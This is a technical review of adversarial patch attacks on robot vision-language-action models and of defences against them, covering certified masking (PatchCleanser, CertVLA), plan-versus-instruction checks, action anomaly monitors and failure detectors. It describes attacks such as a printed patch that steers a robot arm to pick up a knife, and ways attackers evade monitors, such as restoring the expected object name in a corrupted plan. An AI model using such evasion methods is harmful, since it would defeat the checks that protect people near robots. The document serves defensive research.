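Two sensors are independent for this purpose only if an attacker cannot push both towards the same wrong answer with one change. Different hardware is not enough, as the altered traffic cone showed. Readings from a robot's joints come closest because nothing printed or projected can affect them, but for the same reason they provide no evidence about the rest of the scene. Any sensor that can detect a pedestrian must receive light, sound, heat or radio waves from outside, which an attacker may be able to influence.

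Each sensor's data has to be processed separately as well. If one network mixes camera and lidar features early, a patch can affect the combined result before there are two answers to compare. Engineers can avoid this by keeping a separate detector for each sensor, though this somewhat reduces accuracy and takes more computing power. For the comparison to work, both sensors must also measure the same quantity, such as distance, at the same moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies attacks on that timing.

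The sensors used for comparison must also be trustworthy. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) examines lidar units with malicious code in their firmware. This is not a physical attack as defined here, but it matters for any check that trusts lidar. Systems that stopped safely when the lidar data disappeared still accepted false data that looked normal. The paper recommends protecting the sensor's software first and using comparisons with other sensors as a secondary defence.

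Adding sensors can still make an attack harder. Cao, Wang and colleagues suggest adding more cameras and lidars at different positions, since a shape that works from one angle may fail from another. They also suggest possibly adding radar. They did not test either idea, and they warn that shape can affect radar readings too.

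## Masking parts of the image and comparing the resulting actions

Local gradients smoothing, which dampens the sharp edges of a patch, failed against attackers who knew how it worked. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) cites such failures as a reason to build certified defences, which come with a proof. For patches, the proof is limited mainly by the size of the patch. It holds whatever the patch looks like and wherever it appears, so an attacker who knows the defence gains nothing by redesigning the pattern.

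### Covering a patch in an unknown position

PatchCleanser protects image classifiers. If a set of masks is sure to cover any patch up to a given size, at least one of the masked images is free of the attack. To build such a covering set, Xiang and colleagues slide a square mask across the image in steps of s pixels. For a patch p pixels wide, the mask must have a width of at least

$$m=p+s-1$$

so that a patch sticking out of one mask falls entirely within the next. On an image 224 pixels wide, a patch covering 2% of the area is about 32 pixels wide. Six positions along each axis then give steps of 33 pixels, masks 64 pixels wide and 36 masks in total. A smaller set would need fewer runs of the classifier, but each mask would have to hide more of the scene.

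The defence still has to work out which masked image is free of the patch. Suppose a patch on a photograph of a stop sign makes the classifier output "billboard", and only B of three masks, A, B and C, covers the patch. The classifier then outputs "stop sign" with B and "billboard" with A or C. Because the outputs disagree, PatchCleanser takes the image masked with B, which gave the minority label, and adds each of the three masks in turn as a second mask. The output is "stop sign" every time, since B already covers the patch, so the defence returns that label.

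An attacker might try to exploit this rule with a patch that makes the classifier output "tree" when C is the first mask. Adding B covers the patch and changes the output to "stop sign", so the defence discards "tree". Whichever first mask produces a wrong minority label, one of the second masks will cover the patch and change that label. If the defence discards every minority label, it returns the majority label.

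The proof requires the classifier to output the correct label for the clean image under every pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues call this two-mask correctness and check it by trying every pair on labelled test images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their defended classifier correctly labelled 83.9% of clean images. For a patch covering 2% of the image, 62.1% of the test images passed the check, so no patch of that size can reduce the classifier's accuracy on the test set below 62.1%.

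A robot has no correct label to check against, and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that using the classifier's own output instead does not solve this. If a clean image passes this version of the check, the same image cannot pass once a patch has changed the classifier's output. The *MRCert* method applies up to four masks at once and reaches 35.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet images attacked with patches 16 pixels wide.

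### Why actions are harder to compare than labels

A VLA outputs actions as numbers, so covering an empty corner of the bench may change a movement from 0.31 to 0.30. A rule requiring exact agreement would reject almost every action, so the defence needs a tolerance. An attacker could still change the action within that tolerance.

The other difficulty is that each action changes the robot's next camera images. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation by pasting a patch made by Xu and colleagues' method into both of OpenVLA-OFT's camera images, then removing it partway through the task. After five action chunks with the patch present, or two seconds of movement, the model completed 36.2% of the tasks in LIBERO's Long suite, compared with 95.7% after a random patch of the same size.

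Wu and colleagues also replaced the patch with artificial errors in the robot's actions, matched in size to those the patch had caused. The model recovered in 89.9% of episodes when the errors pointed in random directions and in 87.0% when they kept pointing the same way. The damage therefore depends heavily on which errors the attacker causes, as well as on their size.

### How CertVLA accepts an action

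*CertVLA*, released in August 2026, adapts covering masks to robots. Each time the robot needs a new action chunk, the method runs the model on the image with one mask applied and treats the result as a candidate, or anchor. It then runs the model again with each mask in the set added as a second mask, and checks that the action stays close to the anchor. *TrustVLA* also masks parts of the image, but to locate a trigger after an alarm.

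The acceptance rule has four parts:

1. **Measure the distance between actions.** Let B be the anchor and A the action with a second mask added. If the commands that the robot will execute from the chunk contain V values in all, the distance is

$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\frac{|a_v-b_v|}{\eta_v}$$

where a<sub>v</sub> and b<sub>v</sub> are matching values in A and B, and η<sub>v</sub> is the largest change possible from the anchor's value. If a value can range from −1 to 1 and the anchor's is 0.5, the largest possible change is 1.5. A masked prediction of 0.2 therefore contributes 0.3/1.5, or 0.2, to the average.

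2. **Allow for the position of the masks.** Covering the gripper changes an action more than covering the wall. For each pair of masks i and j, the operator collects distances from clean episodes and records the value Q<sub>ij</sub> that 95% of them do not exceed.

3. **Calculate a normalised score.** Divide the distance for each pair by its usual scale, with a tiny constant ε to avoid dividing by zero:

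$$z_{ij}=\frac{d(A_{ij},A_i)}{Q_{ij}+\epsilon}$$

4. **Accept the first anchor that passes every check.** An anchor passes if its scores for all the second masks are at most a threshold τ. The robot then executes the anchor's action, which the model computed with only one part of the image hidden.

The table gives made-up scores for one query with three masks.

| First mask | Adding A | Adding B | Adding C | Highest score |
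|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.0 |

The highest score in each row matters because any of the second masks could be the one that covers the patch. The robot needs only one acceptable anchor, so the query's score is the lowest of the row results, 0.8. An episode is only as good as its worst query, which gives the episode score

$$S=\max_{\text{queries}}\ \min_i\ \max_j\ z_{ij}$$

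If S is at most τ, every query in the episode has at least one anchor that passes.

When no anchor passes, the algorithm returns the one with the lowest recorded score and marks the query as uncertified. That score may understate how much the anchor's action disagrees with the others, because the algorithm stops checking an anchor after its first failure. The robot continues moving, but an operator who wants containment could stop it.

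Averaging over all the values can also obscure a large change in just one. If a second mask reverses the gripper command throughout a chunk but leaves the other six values unchanged, the distance is only 1/7, or about 0.14. The check may miss this, depending on the threshold and the scale for that pair of masks. Adding a separate limit for the gripper would be sensible.

### What the proof establishes and what it assumes

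Let x be the clean image, x′ the same image with a patch, and M<sub>i</sub>(x) the image with mask i applied. If mask j* covers the whole patch, adding it makes the clean and attacked images identical:

$$M_{j^*}(M_i(x'))=M_{j^*}(M_i(x))$$

One of the checks on every anchor is therefore a comparison with an attack-free prediction, although the robot does not know which one. If the anchor passes all the checks, it must pass that one. This gives the first theorem, in which A<sub>i</sub> is the action the robot executes:

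$$d(A^{\text{clean}}_{i,j^*},A_i)\le\tau\,(Q_{i,j^*}+\epsilon)$$

Every accepted action is within a known distance of the action the model would have predicted from the clean scene with two masks applied. This bound holds whether the patch is faint, natural-looking or garish. Unlike the classifier check, the certificate applies to images that are already under attack, but its guarantee is weaker because it does not establish that the masked prediction is correct.

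The second theorem extends this to a whole episode. If every query passes, every executed chunk is consistent with an attack-free prediction, even if the patch moves between queries. However, each comparison starts from wherever the robot is at that point, so the theorem does not guarantee that the robot follows the path it would have taken without the patch.

To guarantee that the robot completes its task in a certified episode, *CertVLA* makes a further assumption, called dual-mask rollout correctness. The assumption is that an episode succeeds whenever all its actions stay within tolerance of attack-free masked predictions.

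The assumption comes close to restating the conclusion. Xiang and colleagues can check their condition by trying every pair of masks on an image, but nobody can try every sequence of actions within the tolerance. *CertVLA* cites tests with random masks as evidence that masked models still behave sensibly, but such tests do not search for the most harmful sequence. Wu and colleagues found that errors chosen by an attacker did far more harm than other errors of the same size, which is a reason for caution. However, those errors may have been larger than this tolerance allows, so the results do not disprove the assumption.

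### Choosing the threshold from clean episodes

The threshold comes from conformal calibration, a method that uses past scores to limit how often a new clean episode will fail. The operator first chooses a permitted rejection rate α and calculates S for n clean episodes, which must be separate from those used to set the scales. With the scores in increasing order, the threshold is the score in position

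$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 clean episodes and a permitted rejection rate of 5%, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new clean episode is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, which gives it at least a 95% chance of scoring no higher than the threshold. At a 5% rejection rate, the operator needs at least 19 episodes.

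This reasoning requires the new episode to be exchangeable with the calibration episodes, meaning that all their possible orderings are equally likely. New lighting, a new task, a bumped camera or a change in how the robot moves can break that condition. For example, a defended robot moves according to masked predictions, so recordings of the undefended robot might not be suitable for calibration. The guarantee also covers only clean episodes, so it doesn't indicate how many attacks the check will catch.

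The main results in *CertVLA* use a permitted rejection rate of 50%. With 99 calibration episodes, the threshold would be the median score. An operator who treated every uncertified episode as an alarm should then expect to interrupt about half of all unattacked episodes, which is too many for a working robot.

The operator can lower the false-alarm rate by choosing a smaller α, but this raises the threshold and lets accepted actions differ more from the attack-free predictions. The proof still holds, but its guarantee is weaker. A failed check is also weak evidence of an attack, since a cluttered scene can make masked predictions disagree, and a patch may be in view even when the check passes.

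### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

*CertVLA* tested four VLAs on LIBERO against patches from Wang, Han and colleagues, patches from Lu, Yu and colleagues, and textured objects. Defended success is the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task with the defence running. Certified success counts only the successful episodes in which every query also passed. The table shows averages across the four LIBERO suites.

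| Model | Patches: defended / certified | Textured objects: defended / certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% / 82.5% | 70.3% / 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% / 94.0% | 78.0% / 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% / 61.8% | 84.0% / 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% / 76.5% | 94.5% / 88.5% |

The defended rates are high. For OpenVLA, they are well above the 60% to 65% that the joint check restored against patches, but the two figures come from different tests, and OpenVLA needed extra training to cope with the masks. The rates for π0 are harder to interpret because the tests of the joint check showed that some patches have little effect on it even without a defence. The averages also include weak results on long tasks. With textured objects, OpenVLA completed only 37% of the Long suite and OpenVLA-OFT 40%.

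Certified success does not count episodes that passed every query and still failed. It would be useful to report how many there were, because that number would directly test the assumption linking certification to task success.

Some of the certified rates are also surprisingly high. If the calibration worked as described, only about half of clean episodes should pass every query, and an attack should make passing harder. Yet OpenVLA-OFT passed every query and succeeded in 94% of episodes with a patch. The calibration episodes may have been harder or longer than the test episodes, or there may have been very few of them. The false-alarm rate in clean episodes would help explain this, but the main results do not include it.

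The robot test used π0.5 on a Piper arm with one fixed camera and one wrist camera. It had ten trials per condition, all on the same pick-and-place task. The arm succeeded in nine trials without a patch, four with a physical patch, and six with both the patch and the defence. In three of those six, every query passed. The difference between four successes and six could easily be chance, so the test is little evidence that the defence works on hardware. It also does not show how much the masks reduce success when there is no attack.

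### How many times the model has to run

The published algorithm runs the model once on the unmasked image, once for each anchor it tries, and once for each second mask it adds. An 8 by 8 set has 64 masks. If the first anchor passes, the algorithm makes 1 + 1 + 64 = 66 model calls. In the worst case, it tries every pair and makes 1 + 64 × (1 + 64) = 4,161 calls.

Most failed queries would need fewer calls because the algorithm abandons an anchor at the first failed check. An engineer could also store and reuse results, since covering region A and then region B with the same colour gives the same image as the reverse order. That would reduce the worst case to 2,081 calls for a model that always gives the same output for the same image.

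OpenVLA-OFT executes eight commands from each chunk at 20 commands a second, so the robot needs a new chunk every 0.4 seconds. An OpenVLA call took just over 100 milliseconds in *TrustVLA*'s tests. At 100 milliseconds each, 66 calls made one at a time would take 6.6 seconds, and 4,161 would take about seven minutes. Processing several masked images together would shorten this by an amount that depends on the hardware. *CertVLA*'s main results include no measured times, and the success rates in LIBERO would not reflect the delay because the simulator waits for the next command. The delay is a bigger problem for a moving car, which may have less than a second before a collision, than for an arm that can pause over a bench.

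The available timings are for classifiers, which are much smaller models. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took an average of 672.4 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor. A faster setting with fewer masks took 78.8 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some frames of a video to save time. A robot that did this would lose the whole-episode guarantee, because that guarantee requires every query to pass.

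They also describe an alternative second round that compares masks with conflicting outputs in pairs. The defence applies both masks together and discards any mask whose label differs from the new output. The number of model calls then grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square, with the same certified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy. A similar comparison might help a robot find a promising anchor sooner, but certifying that anchor would still require all 64 second masks.

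*PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to an intermediate layer of the network instead of the image, so the earlier layers need to run only once. This works only if a patch still affects a limited area at that layer. Many VLAs use transformers as visual encoders, where attention can spread a patch's influence across the image from the first layer. The method would probably require a different encoder for these VLAs.

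*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one, using enough masks to cover every possible patch position several times. Its reported certified accuracy on ImageNet is 75.5% for a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. If the outputs disagree, the defence looks for a label that appears exactly as many times as there are masks covering the patch. The paper's four theorems concern only how many masks cover a patch. They do not rule out an attacker making a wrong label appear that many times, so the certified figures need a further proof.

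The reduction in computation is also doubtful. By Lyu and colleagues' own formula, their settings for a 2% patch require 1,176 masks per image. PatchCleanser needs 36 when all the outputs agree and at most 1,296 when they do not. Lyu and colleagues' computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but that helps little when their mask set is so much larger.

### Attacks outside the proof

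A patch larger than the size bound may not be fully covered by any mask. One of the parameter tests in *CertVLA* sets the bound at 38 pixels, about 3% of the area of a 224-pixel image. The patches that reduced OpenVLA's success to zero in earlier work covered about 5%, so they would exceed this bound. Both defended and certified success fell as the bound was raised. The wrist camera makes the right bound hard to choose, because halving the distance to a patch doubles its apparent width. A patch within the bound at the start of a reach may exceed it by the time the gripper arrives, and the check would not detect this.

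The proof can also fail when there are several patches and no single mask covers them all. Xiang and colleagues extend their method to two patches by treating every pair of masks as one mask. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, they certified 45.8% against two patches that each cover 1% of the image, and 63.2% against one patch that covers 2%. The same extension would turn a robot's 64 masks into 2,016 pairs, so even a query whose first anchor passed would take 2,018 model calls.

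*CertVLA* allows a bounded patch in each camera's view but states its covering condition for a single region. With two cameras, one patch can appear in different places in their images, so a mask at the same position in both might cover the patch in one and miss it in the other. Trying every combination of positions would take 4,096 masks instead of 64.

Laser glare and ultrasound blur can affect the whole image, so no mask of limited size removes them. The proof also assumes that the joint readings and the instruction are correct.

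An attacker may succeed without getting a false action accepted, because a patch that keeps the masked predictions in disagreement leaves the robot with no certified action. Xiang and colleagues raise a similar objection to Minority Reports, an earlier defence that uses masks only to detect patches. An attacker could trigger its alarm every time, so a machine that stopped at each alarm would never finish its work.

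## Watching the plan and the actions for signs of attack

*CertVLA* needs at least 66 model calls to certify one action chunk. Monitors that need less compute use what the model produces in a single call. If a VLA produces a plan before it acts, as some do, a monitor can compare the plan with the instruction. It can also compare any VLA's actions with those from clean runs. Researchers have also trained small networks to predict when a robot is about to fail its task.

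### A printed patch that changes the plan

*TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks three VLAs whose plans take different forms. GraspVLA draws a box around the object it will pick up, MolmoAct traces a path across the image, and InstructVLA writes the next subtask in words. The attacker leaves the instruction unchanged and places on the table a printed patch optimised to make the model plan for a different object.

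Huang and colleagues tested how far a plan controls a model's actions by giving each model an instruction for one task and a plan for another. GraspVLA completed the plan's task in 94.2% of trials and the instruction's task in none. In the other two models, the plan and the instruction had roughly equal influence.

In simulation, the patch made the robot complete the attacker's task in 75.8% of trials on GraspVLA, 48.1% on MolmoAct and 33.7% on InstructVLA. The average was 52.5%, compared with 5.5% for a patch optimised only to change the actions. An attacker who wants a specific wrong behaviour therefore has good reason to target the plan.

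The physical test used GraspVLA on a Franka Panda arm. The arm was told to pick up a carrot, and the patch was meant to make it pick up a knife instead. With the patch uncovered on the table, the plan was wrong for at least one step in 13 of 15 trials, and the arm completed the attacker's task in five. With objects standing on the patch as if it were a tablecloth, the attack succeeded in 19 of 50 trials. A version that looked more like an ordinary picture succeeded in 17 of 50. The plan went wrong more often than the attack succeeded, so a monitor that checks every plan could raise an alarm even when the attack later fails.

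### Checking the plan against the instruction

Huang and colleagues built a different check for each form of plan. For boxes and paths, a separate object detector finds the object named in the instruction, and the check tests whether the plan matches that object's location. For text, a small language model measures how close in meaning the subtask is to the instruction.

| Form of plan | Attacked cases rejected | Clean cases rejected | Time per check |
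|---|---|---|---|
| Box (GraspVLA) | 92.5% | 13.0% | 202 ms |
| Path (MolmoAct) | 87.4% | 23.0% | 114 ms |
| Text (InstructVLA) | 91.9% | 13.9% | 3 ms |

The checks catch most attacks, but they reject too many clean plans for a robot that stops at every alarm. If a robot made ten plans during a task and errors were independent, a 13% false-alarm rate per plan would interrupt about three-quarters of clean runs. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a slower alternative, and it did better on text plans, rejecting every attack and only 4.5% of clean cases.

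These patches were designed to redirect the robot, not to pass the check. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam tested a simpler text check against an attacker who knows how it works. They used DeepThinkVLA, which writes its plan in words, in the LIBERO simulator. The plan score is

$$\phi=0.5\,S_{\text{entity}}+0.2\,S_{\text{direction}}+0.15\,S_{\text{gripper}}+0.15\,S_{\text{parse}}$$

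The entity term uses a list of 29 objects to check whether the plan names the same object as the instruction. The direction and gripper terms check words such as "left" and "grasp" for consistency, and the parse term checks that the plan is a well-formed sentence. A low score is a possible sign of attack.

The researchers corrupted the plan by replacing the correct object with a random one, then made the corruption progressively harder to detect.

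| Change to the plan | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wrong object | 0.996 |
| Wrong object, with direction words matched to the action | 0.991 |
| Wrong object, with the expected object's name put back in | 0.493 |
| Both disguises | 0.259 |

Restoring the expected name defeats the check because only the entity term provides a useful signal. Against the undisguised change, each of the other three terms alone had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. With both disguises, the corrupted plans look more consistent than clean ones, so the AUROC falls well below chance.

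In closed-loop simulation, restoring the name cut the share of episodes flagged from 98.9% to 5.5%, slightly below the 6.3% of clean episodes flagged. Both versions of the attack reduced task success by about 8 percentage points.

The researchers edited the plan's text directly, which an attacker who controls only the scene cannot do. *TRAP* shows that a patch can steer a plan, but not that a patch can produce a plan containing both the wrong object and the expected name. The result from the edited plans is good evidence against checks that match object names, but weaker evidence against checks that interpret the whole plan.

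The loss of only 8 points also suggests that DeepThinkVLA's actions often don't follow its plan. A plan check should be more useful on a model like GraspVLA, where corrupting the plan is the most effective way for an attacker to control the robot.

### Image attacks that barely change the plan score

Trinh, Akhtar and Azam also attacked the camera image, using random noise and a simple optimised disturbance spread over the whole picture. The plan check performed poorly even though these attacks were not designed to evade it. Its AUROC was between 0.551 and 0.692 for the optimised disturbance, 0.625 for moderate noise and 0.463 for the strongest noise. At a threshold that flagged 10% of clean episodes, it caught at most 38% of attacked ones.

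They say this happens because the plan and the action both come from the same corrupted image, so the two shift together and still agree. The average score on clean episodes was 0.867, and no image attack moved the average by more than 0.022.

This explanation seems incomplete, because the entity term compares the plan with the instruction, which the attack didn't change. If the plan had named the wrong object, the score would have fallen even if the action matched the plan. A more likely reason is that most plans still named the right object while the actions went wrong. Measurements support this. The optimised disturbance changed much of the plans' wording, but a standard measure of similarity in meaning stayed above 0.90, where 1 means identical.

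That would also explain why the checks in *TRAP* worked against an image attack. The patch succeeds by making the plan select the wrong object, which is what those checks test for. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam propose that an image attack can move the average score by at most 0.133, the gap between 0.867 and a perfect score of 1. This describes their own results but doesn't limit other attacks, since the score could fall well below 0.867.

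Writing a plan did not measurably protect the model either. Under strong image noise, DeepThinkVLA completed 92.7% of tasks with its plan and 91.2% with the plan suppressed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For this model, the plan's main safety benefit is that a monitor can inspect it.

RD-VLA refines its answer through 12 rounds of internal calculation and produces no written reasoning, so it offers no such benefit. It was also the most fragile of the three models in the study. The table shows task success.

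| Model | Reasoning | No attack | Strong noise | Strong optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 96.5% | 89.0% | 18.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | Written plan | 93.0% | 92.7% | 49.8% |
| RD-VLA | Internal calculation | 89.2% | 14.8% | 0% |

Running RD-VLA for 8 rounds instead of 12 barely changed its sensitivity, so errors do not seem to build up from round to round. The study includes only one model of each kind, and the models differ in size and training, so it cannot show that internal reasoning is fragile in general.

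### Adding a score for unusual actions

An attack that leaves the plan normal may still produce strange movements. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam therefore combined the plan score with a measure of how unusual each action is:

$$s_t=\alpha(1-\phi_t)+(1-\alpha)\psi_t$$

Here φ<sub>t</sub> is the plan score at step t, and α sets the plan's weight. To get ψ<sub>t</sub>, the monitor measures how far the action lies from the average clean action for that task. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, the same kind of measure the joint check applies to image tiles. It then ranks this distance among those from clean runs, so a ψ<sub>t</sub> of 0.9 means the action is more unusual than 90% of clean ones.

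The monitor raises an alarm when s<sub>t</sub> exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold for each α, aiming to flag 8% of clean episodes, and used separate runs for calibration and testing. They applied the monitor to recordings of DeepThinkVLA under the strong optimised attack, with 600 episodes per setting. They counted any episode with an alarm as a failure.

Without a monitor, the model completed 49.8% of the attacked episodes. The last column below follows from the published percentages.

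| Weight on the plan (α) | Clean episodes flagged | Attacked episodes flagged | Success under attack | Failing attacked episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (actions only) | 3.5% | 19.8% | 42.2% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 9.5% | 40.8% | 36.7% | 55% |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 8.5% | 27.7% | 42.2% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 9.0% | 23.7% | 42.8% | 33% |
| 1 (plan only) | 3.7% | 4.2% | 48.8% | 6% |

With equal weights, the combined monitor reduced success from 49.8% to 42.2%. Before calibration, it had scored 24.6 points higher than the plan check alone. The plan check was then using a fixed threshold of 0.7, which flagged between 40% and 67% of clean episodes. This discarded many successful episodes and made the combined monitor look better by comparison. With properly set thresholds for both, the plan check alone scored 6.6 points higher than the combined monitor.

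The threshold of 0.7 had seemed safe in an earlier test, where it caught every undisguised change of object and flagged no clean episodes. The results may differ because the earlier test averaged the plan score over each episode, while the monitor raises an alarm if any single step's score exceeds the threshold.

### What the loss of task success shows

This study counts every alarm as a failure, so a monitor can only lower the success rate or leave it unchanged. The best possible score is 49.8%, which a monitor could achieve by never raising an alarm. The plan check alone comes closest to that score, mainly because it flags only 4.2% of attacked episodes. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam acknowledge that their scoring rule makes improvement impossible, yet they present the lack of improvement as a limit that other defences must overcome. That lack of improvement is weak evidence about whether the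 monitor would make a robot safer.

A rough estimate from the published percentages, with equal weights, is that the monitor flagged 27.7% of attacked episodes. This includes about 7.7 percentage points for episodes that would have succeeded and 20 for episodes that would have failed. If the robot had stopped safely and in time after every alarm, failures without an alarm would have fallen from about 50% of episodes to 30%. Losing the episodes that would have succeeded could be worthwhile for a robot carrying a knife, but not for one sorting toys.

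For RD-VLA, the action score flagged every episode under the strong optimised attack, but the model was already failing all of them, so the monitor could not change the model's success rate. In practice, though, an operator would most want to stop a robot that is certain to fail.

The estimate is optimistic, because an alarm may come after the harm. The study did not measure collisions, force or damage, and it did not connect the monitor to a robot that could respond. All the trials were simulated, and the attacks were digital changes to the whole image rather than printed patches. The combined monitor was also a weak detector, missing 72% of attacked episodes and flagging 8.5% of clean ones. Its main practical advantage is that it takes only about 0.01 milliseconds per step.

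The researchers also optimised the attack to keep the actions looking normal. On the Object suite, this reduced the combined monitor's AUROC from 0.895 to 0.669 and the share of attacked episodes it flagged from 14.0% to 7.3%. On Spatial, the AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.790. This attack adapted only to the action score, so one aimed at both scores might be harder to detect.

### Choosing actions that carry out the plan

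*Do What You Say* (2025) addresses the case where a model writes a sensible plan and then fails to follow it. The robot generates several candidate action sequences. A separate vision-language model then evaluates which sequence would lead to the planned outcome, and the robot executes it. Because the method chooses among sequences instead of raising an alarm, it does not need a fallback whenever one candidate is poor.

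This could make an attack like the one in *TRAP* worse. If the patch has changed the plan from the carrot to the knife, the action that best matches the plan is the one the attacker wants. Checking the action against the plan can help against this attack only if the plan is also checked against the instruction.

Generating several candidate actions also takes time. *SAFE* (2025) reports that producing ten action samples instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST, a version that outputs actions as tokens, about 2.2 times slower. These figures do not include the time a vision-language model would need to judge the candidates.

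### Predicting failure from the model's internal signals

*SAFE* predicts accidental failures by reading the VLA's last internal layer. Its authors noticed that in some models, failures on different tasks produce similar internal signals, so a detector trained on several tasks might work on new ones. The simpler of their two versions works as follows:

1. Run the robot on several tasks and label each run as a success or a failure. The labels do not need to say when the failure began.
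2. At each model call, combine the vectors from the last layer into a single vector e.
3. Train a small network g to give high values during failed runs and low values during successful ones.
4. Add up the outputs so far to get the failure score:

$$s_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t}\sigma(g(e_k))$$

The function σ keeps each output between 0 and 1. Because the score can only rise, the alarm threshold also changes over the run. *SAFE* sets this threshold by conformal calibration on successful runs.

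In simulation, this version had an average AUROC of 0.814 on tasks used in training and 0.780 on new ones, where the best competing method reached 0.739. *SAFE* adds less than a millisecond per model call. On a real Franka arm, with 13 tasks and 60 runs of each, AUROC was 0.868 on tasks used in training but only 0.642 on new ones. In three of the five test settings, the detector also raised more false alarms on new tasks than its calibration was meant to allow.

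*SAFE* often raised an alarm before a human reviewer judged that the robot needed help. With π0-FAST in simulation, it flagged 40% of the failures immediately after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector was probably recognising situations in which the model tends to fail, rather than a mistake in progress. The comparison with reviewers makes the alarms look somewhat earlier than they were, because reviewers sometimes waited until the robot had been stuck for a few seconds.

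### Tracking how the robot and the objects move

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, monitor movement instead of the model's internal signals. Their detector learns only from successful demonstrations, so it needs no examples of failure:

1. Use a segmentation model to outline the relevant objects in each camera frame, and represent each outline by a set of points.
2. Collect the points x from recent frames, along with the robot's joint, gripper and hand positions.
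3. Pass x through a normalising flow, a network whose steps can all be reversed. Training shapes the flow so that movements from successful runs end up near a centre μ chosen for each task.
4. Calculate the anomaly score, which is higher for less probable movements:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{2}\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2-\sum_i\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial y_{i-1}}\right|+\text{constant}$$

Here z is the output of the flow, and y<sub>i−1</sub> is the input to its step f<sub>i</sub>. The first term measures how far the movement is from the centre for the task. The sum corrects for how much each step stretches or compresses the data.

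Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on three staged faults in simulation. Its AUROC was 0.931 when the gripper failed to close, 0.920 when an object slipped from the gripper and 0.968 when the robot moved towards the wrong compartment. GPT-5, used as a monitor about once per second, scored 0.914 and 0.894 on the two gripper faults but only 0.490 on the wrong compartment.

On a real Franka arm running π0, *RC-NF* detected anomalies within 100 milliseconds. In that time, an arm moving at 30 centimetres per second would travel three centimetres. In one demonstration, a drawer closed while the robot was bringing a ball to it. Without the monitor, the model carried on and failed. When the monitor was running, it paused the arm and triggered replanning. In another demonstration, someone took the ball from the gripper and put it back on the table, and the monitor sent the arm back to its starting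 position to try again. These examples show that the response works, but they do not measure the false-alarm rate on the real arm.

### Why an attack is a different problem from an accident

The main experiments in *SAFE* and *RC-NF* do not include an attacker, but a failure detector could still catch an attack that makes the robot behave strangely. Either detector would probably flag the patched arm in Tae and Lee's tests, which closed its gripper about 40 steps too early. In *TMT*'s real-robot test, a simple detector based only on the robot's state also caught every backdoor attack.

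A robot that skilfully carries out the wrong task is harder to detect than one that fails at the right task. The failures used to train *SAFE* include missed grasps, dropped objects and arms that freeze. An arm that smoothly picks up a knife instead of a carrot may look much more like a success in its movements and the model's internal signals.

*RC-NF* may cope better because it compares the movement with the one expected for the instructed task. Its strong result on the wrong-compartment fault is encouraging because that fault resembles a hijacked goal. However, it gets the objects' positions from a camera, and a patch that misleads the VLA might also mislead the segmentation model. In the real-robot tests, π0 used a wrist camera and a fixed camera, while the monitor used only the fixed one, so a patch visible only to the wrist camera could not affect the monitor's view.

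Unlike an accident, an attacker who knows the detector can also adapt to it, as Trinh, Akhtar and Azam did with the action score. Future missed grasps will probably resemble past ones, so past failures are useful training data for detecting accidents. Running an adaptive version of the attack from *TRAP* against *SAFE* and *RC-NF* would show how much of their accuracy on accidents carries over to attacks.

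## False alarms, detection delay and attackers who know the detector

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would raise a false alarm about every 10 seconds. If errors in different frames are independent, the detector would need a rate of about 3 in 100 million frames to average one false alarm per 1,000 hours.

Published rates are far from that. The joint check in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* wrongly flagged 1.7% of clean frames on OpenVLA and 0.9% on π0. At 10 frames a second, those rates would produce a false alarm about every 6 seconds on OpenVLA and every 11 seconds on π0. A robot that checks only one image per action chunk, every 0.4 seconds, would still get about 650 false alarms in an eight-hour shift at the lower rate.

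How much a false alarm matters depends on the response it triggers. *Detect and Suppress* allows its detector a false-alarm rate of up to 2%, but an alarm only makes the defence suppress one internal feature of the model. The robot keeps working, so a false alarm is much less disruptive than one that stops the robot.

Very low false-alarm rates also take a long time to demonstrate. *TrustVLA* raised no alarms in 4,000 clean episodes. If each episode lasted 15 seconds, that is about 17 hours without an alarm, which rules out only rates above roughly one every six hours (at 95% confidence). Demonstrating a rate of one per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

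### Why most alarms could be false

If attacks are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a fleet of robots carries out a million tasks a year, and its detector flags 95% of attacked tasks and 1% of clean ones. Nobody knows how often attackers will target robots, so the table uses three invented frequencies.

| Invented attack frequency | Attacked tasks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
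|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
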